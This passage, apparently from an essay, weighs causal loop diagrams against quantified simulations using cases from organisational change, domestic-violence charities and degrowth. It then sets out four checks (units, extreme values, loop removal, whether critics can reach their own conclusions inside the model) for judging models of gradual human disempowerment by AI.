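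A successful match doesn't show that the theory is true, either. Mashayekhi and Tyre's *Dynamics of Punctuated Organizational Change* describes a model that produces bursts of change from different causes. Unsolved problems pile up and lower productivity, and managers come to doubt their current routines. If two sets of causes give the same pattern, researchers have to test the causes directly, for example by checking whether managers' doubts grow before a reorganisation.

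### Is a diagram without numbers worth having?

Sterman and Sastry both turned the theories they studied into equations, which some system dynamics researchers think can be a mistake. Geoff Coyle argued in 2000 that when important variables are "soft", like morale or trust, inventing numbers for them can make a model more misleading than the diagram it came from. Jack Homer and Rogelio Oliva replied in 2001 that people can't reliably work out how a system will behave by looking at a diagram. George Richardson had warned about causal loop diagrams well before this exchange, partly because they hide the difference between stocks and flows. For example, if the yearly loss of human influence falls from four points to two, influence is still falling, but a reader following the arrows may expect it to recover.

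The case for diagrams is strongest where people have overlooked a loop altogether. Mathur and Bitra (2024), in *Systems Thinking makes you Wise, System Dynamics helps you test your Wisdom*, describe a 2018 workshop with charities that help survivors of domestic violence. Funding had grown for years, but violence hadn't fallen and had perhaps increased. The charities' diagram showed a likely reason, without anyone having to quantify women's independence. As women became more independent, some men felt threatened and became more controlling and violent, which reduced the women's independence again. The charities had worked mostly with women, and some participants concluded that they needed more programmes for men.

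Mathur and Bitra later built a small simulation of the same loops, with women's independence as its only stock. In the model, men responded to a rise in independence two years later, and independence swung up and down without settling at the charities' goal. The diagram hadn't shown these swings. When they raised the level of independence that men would accept by 25%, the swings shrank and average independence rose. When they also lowered the charities' goal by 25%, the swings shrank further, but independence ended up lower than in the previous run. Mathur and Bitra recommended that both sides moderate their goals.

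I think this supports Coyle. The advice that a women's charity should aim for less independence comes from made-up numbers on a scale without units, and from treating steadiness as success. Violence, the original problem, isn't a variable in the simulation. Mathur and Bitra see the case as an argument for using both methods, and the swings are a fair point in their favour.

Homer and Oliva's worry also has a good example in *Exploring Degrowth Pathways Using System Dynamics* (Bennich, Bongers and Collste, 2015), a study of proposals for reducing the energy and materials that economies use. In the causal loop diagrams, the proposals seemed to have large effects. The researchers then added two of them, work sharing and protected reserves of natural resources, to World3, the simulation behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, and the large effects didn't appear. They suspect that World3's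 structure may be to blame more than the proposals. They may be right, but if they hadn't run the simulation, they would have had no reason to doubt the large effects.

*The Limits to Growth* also contained the first published causal loop diagrams in system dynamics, according to Mathur and Bitra. The book used them to explain an existing simulation to the public. People who draw a diagram first and never simulate it are relying on it for more than it was designed to do.

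Both sides can be right about different claims. A diagram is enough to point out that governments funded by AI might listen less to voters, and inventing a number for that link would add little. But a diagram can't show whether a loss of influence would be irreversible, because that depends on how the system behaves over time. Model A and Model B had the same diagram, and influence recovered in only one of them. Testing that claim requires equations, and when the numbers in them are guesses, the modeller should try a wide range and report which conclusions hold throughout.

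### Four checks for a model of disempowerment

These cases suggest four checks that a reader can apply to any model of disempowerment, usually without much mathematics.

1. Do the units agree? In Sterman's model, dividing people by person-years per puzzle gives puzzles per year, as it should. (His list of variables wrongly labels difficulty as having no units, but his graphs have it right.) In a model of disempowerment, the couplings are the likeliest place for trouble. If economic influence is in dollars and political influence is in seats in parliament, the coupling has to be in seats per dollar per year, and the modeller has to defend that number. Putting everything on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the units agree, but the number is no easier to defend.

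2. What happens at extreme values? Sterman's scientists can never change their minds once their confidence is exactly 1, and a paradigm with no members can never recruit any. He intended the first result, and the second means that the model can't cover how a paradigm begins. The three-domain model used earlier fails this check. At a coupling of 0.06, losses reach 100% in year 55 and then keep rising, which is impossible. That model is useful for finding the threshold at which losses run away, but not for describing a society that has lost nearly everything. Setting AI pressure to zero is another good test, because if influence still falls, the modeller needs to explain why.

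3. What happens when one loop is switched off? This is how Sterman found that revolutions depended on puzzles getting harder and not on scientists' stubbornness. In the three-domain model with a coupling of 0.05, people eventually lose all their influence. If losing influence over the state no longer harms their influence over the economy, but the other five couplings stay the same, the losses settle at 40% in the economy and 60% in both culture and the state. Total loss therefore needs all six couplings, and evidence against any one of them would change the outcome.

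4. Could critics of the theory reach their own conclusion inside the model? Someone who believes that science simply accumulates knowledge can get that result from Sterman's model by changing a single exponent to zero. The argument is then about whether puzzles really get harder, which historians can study. Kuhn's own followers were worse off, because no setting of the first model would let a rival paradigm gain strength during a crisis. Sahoo's equation gives critics no such setting either, since it has no recovery term.

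The fourth check applies to the critics' models too. Jedlička should be able to get a recovery by making resistance stronger or earlier, and Kulveit's group should be able to get a collapse from the same equations by making AI erode people's capacity to resist. Tom thinks well-aligned AI could serve people faithfully even if they didn't steer it, so he needs separate variables for how much influence people have and how well they are served. A model that merges the two rules out his view, whatever numbers are used.
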